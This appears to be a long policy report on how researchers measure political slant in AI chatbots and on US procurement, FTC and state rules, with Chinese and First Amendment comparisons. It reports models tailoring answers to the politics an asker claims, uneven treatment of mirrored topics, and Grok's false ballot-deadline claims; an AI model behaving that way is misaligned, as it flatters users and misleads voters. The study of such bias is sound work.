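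*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggests asking members of the public on each side whether an answer represents their view fairly, then choosing the answer with the highest level of approval that all sides can reach at once. If 80 percent of tariff supporters and 40 percent of opponents approve of one answer, and 60 percent of each group approve of another, the second wins. This makes neutrality measurable, though both sides might approve of an answer that leaves out an awkward fact.

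### Questionnaires and who seems to be asking

The oldest way to measure a chatbot's politics is to give it a quiz designed for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, scores agreement or disagreement with 62 statements on an economic and a social scale. Models usually score on the left, and not only in American tests. *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a test using a candidate quiz from Denmark's 2022 election, in which every chatbot scored at or left of the centre.

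But quiz scores are unstable. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Paul Röttger and others showing that minor paraphrasing could change them. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight openly available models from Google and Alibaba in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other conditions. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly affected the scores. A quiz that demands "agree" or "disagree" rules out the qualified answer a chatbot would normally give, so small changes in wording can flip its answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer quiz questions.

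Törnberg and Schimmel found a more troubling source of instability: models answer differently depending on the politics the asker claims. They collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the Political Compass and two sets of Pew Research Center questions. They then compared the answers to 500 especially partisan Pew questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of these questions. When it began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85 and 93 percent.

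Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models respond to an anonymous quiz as if someone on the left were asking. When asked who was behind the questions, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, and in 75 percent of cases they identified the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted. The results also fit a simpler explanation: a model that starts well to the left has more room to move right. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the original lean is real. But their experiment shows that a model's quiz score depends on who seems to be asking, so a Republican who mentions her politics may get quite different answers from the ones the auditor recorded.

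### Asking Americans of both parties

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had ordinary people judge slant instead of using quizzes. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs, with the models' names removed. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 ratings, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Participants thought Google's models were the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they saw a left lean in nearly every model's answer to 18 of the 30 questions.

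This is some of the strongest evidence of a lean because the parties agreed, and Democrats had no obvious reason to complain. But the study measured perceptions, and people can perceive an accurate statement as slanted. The researchers limited this problem by asking mostly about trade-offs between values. They also told the models to be neutral. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes their finding that the answers then expressed more ambivalence, users saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Panels of this size are too expensive to assemble for every new release.

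Presenting several views may not be enough to satisfy such a panel. When Fisher and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the same period, it presented several views in 99.3 percent of its answers to questions about political opinions. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75 percent of the time. Even if the labels were right, an answer can present several views and still make one sound better.

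### The same questions under different conditions

In June 2026, The Washington Post put the questions from this study to six newer models and asked for answers of at most 30 words. Schaul sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 70 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

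OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The LessWrong critique replicated them, then changed the conditions one at a time. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
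| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, a policy most Republicans reject. The critique kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of each party's voters favoured the answer assigned to their side. This sensible filter removed cases where a model scored as left-wing for opposing authoritarianism. Some of the Post's instructions also affected the answers in unexpected ways. Telling the model not to give "the essay" a title seemed to make its answers more one-sided, possibly because essays usually argue for something, but the difference was within the margin of error.

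GPT-5.5 looks more slanted under the critique's stricter standard than it does in the last row. That standard counted any preference for the left's arguments as leaning left, and 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions met it, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. Two other AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did this scoring, and humans spot-checked it. GPT-5.5 usually mentioned both sides when it had room to, but it often favoured one of them.

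### Companies as their own examiners

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The test checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 for no bias to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reported about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models. Emotionally charged liberal questions biased the answers more than emotionally charged conservative ones.

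OpenAI wrote the standard, the questions and the reference answers, and GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being tested, graded the responses. The test excluded web search, so it misses any slant from retrieved pages. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, an overall rate of 0.01 percent could mean bias in 2 percent of political answers.

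MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the Media Research Center, disputed OpenAI's claim that bias appears mainly when prompts are emotional. Its researchers had asked ChatGPT to say in one word which party was more responsible for that year's government shutdown. The group was right that the wording was calm, but a one-word answer leaves no room for balance, which is the same flaw found in a forced-choice quiz.

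Anthropic's test, published a month later, uses pairs of mirrored requests, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health care policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides equally well. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic released the questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test.

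Claude placed two competitors slightly above itself, which counts against the suspicion that a grader favours its maker. GPT-5, grading a sample, agreed with Claude on 92 percent of pairs, although Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gave more weight to whether both answers were equally detailed and persuasive. The models were not tested under the same conditions, because Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt, which includes instructions to be balanced, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic had also trained Claude for the quality it was measuring. A high score means that a model helps both sides about equally when they ask for help, but it is weak evidence of which side the model favours when someone asks an open question.

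AI graders save money, but they may miss the same things as the models they grade. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2 percent of far-right content.

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reran Anthropic's test on newer models in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent, but Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent, down from Grok 4's earlier 96 percent. Grok 4.3 may have been worse than Grok 4, or the change of grader and settings may have lowered its score.

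Their own test is much harsher. It uses 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan, and checks whether a model praises and criticises both in similar ways. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write the same attack on Islam. On a scale where 100 percent means no difference in tone and framing, GPT-5.5 scored 38 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5 percent, with GPT-5.5 judging the answers. The test finds differences that a reader of a single answer would miss, but it assumes both topics in a pair deserve the same treatment. Obama and Reagan had different records, so honest criticism of them should differ somewhat.

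### Testing treatment instead of opinions

Rozado and Tetlock's framework addresses that difficulty by scoring what a model favours separately from how well it reasons. Viewpoint preference measures how strongly the model favours a side. Epistemic integrity, which runs from 0 to 1, covers fair weighing of evidence, accurate recall, good forecasting and the ability to describe other people's views. They define bias as viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity). A model with a preference of 0.6 and an integrity of 0.5 therefore has a bias of 0.3, but if its reasoning were perfect, with an integrity of 1, its bias would be 0.

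The formula captures the idea that a lean justified by evidence isn't a fault. But it also gives a bias of zero to any perfectly centrist model, however badly it reasons, even one that treats a flat Earth as an open question. Anyone using the formula would also need to check the integrity score.

To measure fair weighing of evidence, Rozado and Tetlock use "turnabout tests", which keep the evidence the same and switch the politics attached to it. A model might grade the same mathematical proof or CV twice, once with a left-wing author and once with a right-wing one. This detects unequal treatment directly, which suspension totals on social media could not do. In a 2026 update, Rozado reported that results for thirty models showed only a modest bias toward the left when the politics belonged to a person, and that more capable models showed less of it. The bias was larger when the evidence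 itself was political, such as data on whether a policy worked, and more capable models did no better. Telling models to ignore politics or reason more carefully reduced the bias but did not remove it. Rozado gave no effect sizes, and he and Tetlock have yet to run the same tests on people, who may well do worse.

### Direction, size and trend

A 2026 study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, suggests that chatbots lean left less uniformly than is usually thought. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that almost a quarter of the answers failed a neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right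 4 times as often as left. Brookings found that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots whose answers had shifted notably with politics in Washington.

It is therefore fairly well established that most American chatbots, when they lean on American political questions, usually lean left. This holds whether researchers, voters or other AI models do the grading. Grok is the exception in only some tests. These results don't show that developers wanted the lean, but *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that found models tend to share the outlook of the companies and countries that build them.

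The size of the slant is much less certain because it depends heavily on the test conditions. GPT-5.5's results ranged from 15.8 to 80 percent. Even the ranking of models changes from test to test. Gemini was the most balanced model in the Post's test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro finished last in a test by Vetto, a small company that ran 54 election scenarios as conversations of nearly 30 messages, with four AI models as judges. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Gemini. A chatbot that gives balanced short answers may still drift towards a persistent user's views over a long conversation, which most tests would miss because they stop after one reply.

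Evidence about the trend is weaker still. OpenAI measured its 30 percent improvement with its own test, and according to the LessWrong critique, the models of 2026 are much more even-handed than those of 2024. Rozado's results suggest that the improvement may apply only to easier cases. These tests cover models up to about the summer of 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The questions and graders also change from one study to the next, so a better score may only mean that the test was easier. Metaxa and Engler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call for continuous monitoring of how AI systems affect politics. If the monitors kept their questions and grading fixed for several years, they could tell whether the models had changed.

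## Rules aimed at what chatbots say

The US government has begun to act on the political leanings of chatbots before researchers have agreed on how to measure them. It can refuse to buy models that don't meet its conditions, and it can use consumer-protection law to accuse a company of deceiving the public about how its chatbot works. Officials can use both powers without a new act of Congress, even against companies that hold no licence.

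### Conditions on what agencies buy

President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23, 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers to suit an ideology. The order's main example of such an ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". As an example of the problem, its preamble cites an image generator that changed the race of America's founders, as Gemini did in 2024.

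Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The second exception lets a company satisfy the neutrality principle by revealing its system prompt, specifications or test results, without proving that its model is neutral. The order is therefore milder than its title suggests. Developers steer every model somehow, so agencies that insisted on strict neutrality would have nothing to buy, but they can easily check whether a company has handed over a document.

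In a memo of December 11, 2025, "Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles", the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. For an ordinary purchase, the company must supply its acceptable use rules, a summary of the model's training and limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, bias tests and the training steps that affect accuracy. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to write these requirements into their purchasing procedures.

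In June 2026 the government proposed a standard contract clause that goes further and turns the two principles into duties of the contractor. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) reproduces the clause, under which the contractor "must not intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" into the model's output. That sentence omits the order's exception for judgements that users request or can readily see. Unless the final rule restores the exception elsewhere, companies will have to promise a neutral model, not just describe the one they have. The clause was still a proposal at the end of July.

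### Whether the purchasing order is lawful

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has argued that the order is probably lawful because the government is acting as a customer. On this reasoning, an agency can decide how a chatbot it buys should answer, just as it can decide what a leaflet it commissions says. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and sell what it likes to everyone else.

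The main limit on this power comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that received federal funds for fighting AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it controlled what the groups said on their own time and with their own money. An agency can therefore set terms for the model its staff will use, but it can't make the contract depend on the politics of the version the company sells to the public. The order stays within this limit because it covers only what agencies buy.

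The digital rights group EFF criticised the order in 2025, mainly for its likely effects. It argued that large contracts lead companies to build in features they would otherwise leave out, and that these features then reach ordinary users. It also feared that companies would stop trying to reduce bias, so the government would make decisions about people with less accurate models. By July 2026, however, EFF accepted in a joint filing with two other digital rights groups, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), that the order "may well be permissible" for the government's own purchases. The groups objected to applying the order's list of disfavoured ideas, which includes critical race theory and systemic racism, to products sold to the public.

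So the disagreement is mostly about what companies will do, and there is little sign yet of the effect EFF predicted. In Brookings' tests, only Grok had shifted with politics in Washington. A company can also give an agency's version its own system prompt at almost no cost, so it has less reason to change the public version. EFF's prediction is more plausible for training, because a second model is expensive to train and maintain.

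Officials can also reward or punish a company without invoking the two principles. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the Defense Department gave xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, which he called radical and "woke". The two cases don't clearly show that officials acted on viewpoint, because the department had given Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts of the same size in the summer of 2025, and its later dispute with Anthropic was mainly about military uses of Claude. Still, a president's power to make every agency drop a supplier is a much stronger threat than a contract clause.

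### The FTC's theory of suppressed accuracy

The order on purchasing urged caution about regulating the workings of AI models sold to the public. A less cautious second order, signed on December 11, 2025, aimed to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, called for legislation to override them, and directed the FTC's chairman to explain when a state law that alters a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the FTC Act. The FTC responded on July 1, 2026 by proposing the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

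The FTC bases its argument on how AI companies advertise. Under Section 5, a company deceives its customers if its claims, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that affects their choices. The FTC says that by selling their products as tools for solving problems, AI companies have promised the best output their technology and resources allow. As evidence, it quotes OpenAI's statement that it is working to make AI "more useful and reliable", Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking".

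The FTC infers from this marketing that consumers reasonably expect AI systems "to produce truthful and accurate outputs", a conclusion quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The FTC adds that more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

A company steers its model, in the FTC's sense, when it directs the answers toward a goal that users did not ask for and would not expect. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" when answering a factual question. A company might also steer to promote equity, to avoid politically inflammatory answers or to advance its employees' politics. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC treats the company's reasons as irrelevant, whether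 they are profit, public pressure or obedience to state law.

A company does not violate Section 5 when its model hallucinates because of technical limits, but it might if it exaggerates how rarely this happens. The FTC also does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. It accepts that a model has to balance accuracy against brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes want fiction.

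A company that does steer can avoid liability by telling users clearly that its system puts other goals ahead of theirs. A line in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a notice that appears once and is then found only in the fine print. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice has to be. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* observes that the FTC gives little guidance on what would be enough in practice.

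Finally, the FTC says that a company can't excuse deceptive steering by pointing to a state law that required it, and that a state law requiring deception is invalid because it conflicts with Section 5. The agency names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example.

The commissioners voted 2-0 to approve the proposal, and the public had until July 31 to comment. The FTC does not appear to have finalised it, as the Federal Register still listed only the proposal at the end of August. Spencer Fane had expected a final version by the autumn.

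Even a final version would not be binding law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls a policy statement the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. The FCC issued a statement of principles for the internet in 2005 and tried to enforce them against Comcast, a cable company, three years later. The D.C. Circuit threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because policy statements give an agency no power that Congress has withheld. To give its theory legal force, the FTC would have to sue a company and win.

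### The case for the theory

The theory works best against an outright lie. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot that treats both parties equally, but secretly instructs it in the system prompt to favour one party's candidates. People who chose the chatbot because of the advertisement did not get what the company promised. The FTC could prove this by comparing the advertisement with the prompt, without deciding which candidates deserved praise. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. They also approve of cases the FTC has brought over AI products, such as one against a company that said its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

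The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that studies threats from hostile governments, publicly supported the proposal. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) urges the FTC to go further and make companies label answers that rely heavily on Chinese, Russian or Iranian state media. FDD's own research found such outlets overrepresented in American chatbots' answers about international conflicts. FDD thinks this is because the outlets publish a lot, are free to read and appear widely across the web.

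FDD's label has an advantage over the FTC's disclosure because the company would only have to identify where its information came from, a factual matter. But a developer whose model picks up Russian propaganda from the open web has not steered it toward anything, so FDD is asking for a different rule that covers unintended slant.

### Objections to the FTC as judge

Most of the FTC's other critics agree that it can punish false advertising, but object that its proposal would have it judge the answers too. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a single fact in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but that nobody can say whether a model's behaviour as a whole is accurate, or whether a search engine's ranking is. An official looking for "ideological distortion" has to compare the model with something, and no unsteered version exists.

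The groups' best example is vaccines. The World Health Organization's vaccine-safety committee reviewed 31 studies and five broader analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, under the Trump administration, now says this claim is not evidence-based. An FTC answerable to the same president could call a chatbot's answer a distortion for following the WHO, and a later administration could do the same to a chatbot that followed the CDC. The proposal doesn't say how the FTC would settle such a dispute.

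Szóka, Jung and Boulton, of the free-market think tank TechFreedom, object that the FTC has misread the marketing. Courts treat vague boasts as puffery, not factual promises, because nobody can test them. The 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana* promised accuracy, fairness and freedom from political prejudice, far more than OpenAI's hope of becoming "more useful and reliable". Szóka and colleagues think the FTC could never have policed the encyclopedia's articles based on that promise.

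They also examine the claim that people accept AI answers without checking more than 90 percent of the time. The claim comes from a *Forbes* article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7 percent of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. People may not check because they are busy or because the answer doesn't matter much to them. The figure would also miss anyone who checked the answer outside the conversation. It is very weak evidence of whether users believe that a chatbot is politically neutral, and the FTC cites no survey that asked them.

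ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that the companies warn users about mistakes. OpenAI says accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Grok's terms include a warning not to rely on its answers as truth. These warnings would help a company accused of promising perfection, but they don't address the FTC's main charge, because a user who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes still doesn't know whether its developer has told it to favour one side.

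A 2020 ruling suggests which claims about chatbots a court might let regulators challenge. The FTC had sued Agora Financial over a book that offered a method for treating diabetes. A federal judge in Maryland let the FTC challenge two advertising claims, that the method had nothing to do with diet and that science had proven it, because anyone could check them against the book and the evidence. But she would not assess the medical advice in the book itself. The same reasoning would allow a case against a company that invented its chatbot's score on a test of political balance, but probably not against one that called its chatbot "truth-seeking".

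Disclosure doesn't satisfy these critics either. The Supreme Court lets government require companies to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. A notice saying that a chatbot puts ideology ahead of accuracy would make the company admit to a fault, when it may sincerely believe that its choices make the answers better. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a requirement to publish system prompts might survive in court, because the prompt already exists and the company would not have to characterise its own politics. In its filing (ACLU 2026), the American Civil Liberties Union worries that the FTC would use even a disclosure rule to police editorial decisions.

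Among the civil rights groups, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) concentrated instead on software that screens tenants, borrowers and job applicants, and argued that bias is itself a form of inaccuracy. It complained that the FTC had not identified any consumer whom a company had deceived by complying with a civil rights law or a state AI law. It expects the proposal to discourage companies from obeying such laws. The National Consumer Law Center took a similar position in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*.

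Correcting for bias can make a system more or less accurate, depending on where the bias comes from. The FTC once brought a case against RealPage, whose tenant-screening tool sometimes attached criminal records to the wrong people. If such errors fall mostly on black applicants, fixing them makes the tool both fairer and more accurate. But suppose the records are correct and one group misses more rent payments, perhaps because its members earn less. Requiring the tool to approve both groups at the same rate would then make it worse at predicting who will pay. The FTC writes as if correcting for bias always reduced accuracy, while its civil rights critics write as if it nearly always improved accuracy.

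The critics disagree most about what role the states should play. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the FTC's view that Colorado's law interferes with free speech, but doesn't want a federal agency to replace the states as the judge of truth. ICLE prefers one national policy and asks the FTC to revise its statement. The Lawyers' Committee wants the FTC to withdraw the statement and leave the state protections alone. The ACLU separates speech from conduct, arguing that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what a chatbot will say, but not a landlord's use of software to turn people away because of their race.

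### Colorado's law and the alleged conflict

Colorado passed its original AI act in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions about people. xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Within days, a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing the act, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The legislature repealed and replaced the act in May. The FTC issued its proposal after the rules that had provoked it were repealed, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

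The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers software that substantially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Developers have to document how their systems work, and businesses that use them have to notify the people affected. If someone proves discrimination under existing state law, the act determines how much of the blame the developer bears. The act excludes systems that are not meant for such decisions, so it hardly affects what a chatbot says about tariffs or presidents. The FTC says in a footnote, however, that the new version still "poses many of the same concerns", since a company might distort its system's output to avoid liability for what customers do with it.

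Even if some companies did that, it would not create the conflict the FTC describes. A federal law can override a state law when nobody can obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. By the FTC's own account, a company that adjusts its output and clearly says so has deceived nobody. It could comply with Colorado's act and, by publishing a notice, with Section 5 too. Only a state law that required companies to hide the adjustment would make this impossible, and Colorado's requires them to disclose more. ICLE, which dislikes much state AI regulation, knew of no state law that forces a company to break the FTC Act.

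States have also tried to stop election falsehoods made with AI. California banned people from knowingly spreading certain deceptive AI-made material about candidates near an election, and Hawaii passed a similar law. Federal courts struck down both, in 2025 and 2026. The ACLU cites the cases as protecting AI-generated political speech. The plaintiffs included a satirist and a satirical website, whose jokes depend on attributing false statements to politicians. These laws applied to people who spread the material, but a rule that punished chatbot companies for false answers about candidates would raise the same First Amendment problem, because the amendment protects many false statements about politics.

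False statements about how to vote are easier to regulate. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that a state may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Regulators can enforce such a ban without deciding what counts as political balance, because a filing deadline is either right or wrong. But the ban would not have covered Grok's false claims about ballot deadlines in 2024 unless someone at xAI had intended to mislead voters. The FTC's exemption for honest error leaves the same gap. Under both approaches, companies would correct unintended errors, the most common kind of false answer, only if they chose to.

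### Fox News, the platforms and Apple News

The FTC had refused to act on a very similar theory before. In July 2004 the liberal group MoveOn.org asked it to investigate Fox News for using the slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, Timothy Muris, rejected the idea the same day, even though the slogan was advertising for a profitable business. He said there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". In 2017 Fox replaced the slogan with "Most watched. Most trusted.", and the FTC could check the first of those claims against the ratings.

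Republicans made the next attempt in May 2020, when President Trump signed an order asking the FTC to consider acting against social media platforms that removed posts in ways that contradicted their public promises. The chairman, Joe Simons, answered that the FTC's authority concerned commercial speech, "not political content curation", and the FTC brought no case. Simons was a Republican refusing a Republican president, so his answer is harder to attribute to party loyalty than Muris's rejection of a complaint against a conservative network. By August, White House aides were interviewing people to replace Simons.

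The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had reached a similar result that February. PragerU, a conservative video producer, had sued YouTube for restricting its videos after YouTube promised that everyone deserved a voice. The court held that the promise was opinion or puffery, which nobody could prove false.

In February 2026 the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, took the position that Muris and Simons had rejected. He wrote to Apple about reports that its news app favoured left-wing outlets, and warned that this might breach Section 5 if it contradicted what Apple had told its users. The Cato Institute says the proposal on AI rests on nearly the same argument.

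The wording of Section 5 did not change between 2004 and 2026, but the chairman's view of his job and his relationship with the president did. According to the FTC's announcement, Ferguson said that public comments on the AI proposal would help produce a policy that advances Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. A future Democratic chairman could use the same theory to say that a company had broken its promise of accuracy because its chatbot was sceptical of climate science.

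### China's official values

China avoids the problem of defining neutrality by telling companies which values to follow. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms national unity. They also require companies to prevent discrimination and improve accuracy, but companies know to follow official doctrine where it conflicts with accuracy. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, which gives the government the kind of leverage over chatbots that the FCC has over stations.

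A Chinese technical standard from 2024 shows how detailed such control can become. Before releasing a model, a company tests it on questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers have to be acceptable. The company also keeps two lists of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of those tested. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those tested.

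The last requirement, a limit on refusals, addresses a weakness of the fairness doctrine, which gave stations a reason to avoid controversy. Without the limit, a cautious Chinese company could make its chatbot decline any question that touched on politics. The limit works because officials have already decided which subjects a chatbot must discuss and what it may say about them. American regulators would have to make the same decisions to copy it, but under *Moody* the government may not impose its own idea of ideological balance on private speakers.

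Chinese rules govern what a chatbot says about the Communist Party, but they don't seem to give it a distinctive position on American taxes or gun control. In The Washington Post's test, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek leaned left on American political questions almost as often as ChatGPT. State control may still influence models built abroad through their training data. FDD cites research published in *Nature* in May 2026 which found that state control of the media influences language models. Governments that censor their press fill the web with favourable text, and developers in other countries then train their models on it.

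## When the company's own product is the speaker

A model's answers are mostly new sentences that nobody outside the company wrote, whatever text it learned from. This is the first large difference from the earlier cases. WGCB aired Billy James Hargis's programme, Google linked to other companies' websites, and Facebook showed people what their friends had posted. The difference from broadcasting is smaller, because stations also aired their own news and editorials. But search engines and social media platforms could nearly always say that someone else had written the disputed words.

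### Arguments that need a third party

Fred Cook wanted airtime, Foundem wanted its old place in the rankings, and suspended Twitter users wanted their accounts back. Each needed a company's help to reach an audience. Chatbots rarely put anyone in that position, because people don't submit their own writing to them for publication. A reader who dislikes Claude's answer on tariffs can only ask Anthropic to make Claude give a different one.

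It is therefore unclear who could claim a right of reply, and there is no outside speech for a must-carry rule to cover. The law in *Tornillo* required *The Miami Herald* to print a candidate's words beside its own. An order to balance a chatbot's answers would change the company's own text, which is a greater intrusion if that text counts as protected speech. Publishers are the main exception, because a news site that a chatbot never cites when it searches the web has much the same complaint as Foundem.

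A company's defence that it only carries other people's speech is also weaker when its own product writes the answer. In 2018 Sundar Pichai could tell Congress that the pictures of Trump in searches for "idiot" came from pages that other people had made. Google tried a similar defence in Germany over an AI Overview. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* recounts that users who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, were shown an AI Overview that described the company as "known for dubious business practices". The Overview had confused the publishers with other companies that were under suspicion.

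According to UTS (2026), Google relied on the rule that protects search engines when they list third-party content, and argued that it had not adopted that content as its own. The court held Google responsible anyway and ordered it to remove the statements. No one else had accused these publishers of misconduct, so they had no other author to pursue. Google is challenging the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

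Companies can still try to blame the user. Stanciuc (July 2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user* that xAI had sued one of its users, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, while other lawsuits blamed xAI for what Grok produced. The argument has some force when a user asks for the harmful output, but almost none when someone asks an innocent question and gets a false accusation in reply. Sunstein (2024) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that if someone tells a chatbot to libel a neighbour and then posts the result, the usual rules for people who spread a libel apply to him.

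### Whether the output is protected speech

The leading American case on whether the First Amendment covers chatbot output arose from a suicide, not a political dispute. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with one of its chatbots, which was based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her suit. Courthouse News reported that the company cited earlier cases in which families had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and Dungeons and Dragons.

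In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the suit go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025)).

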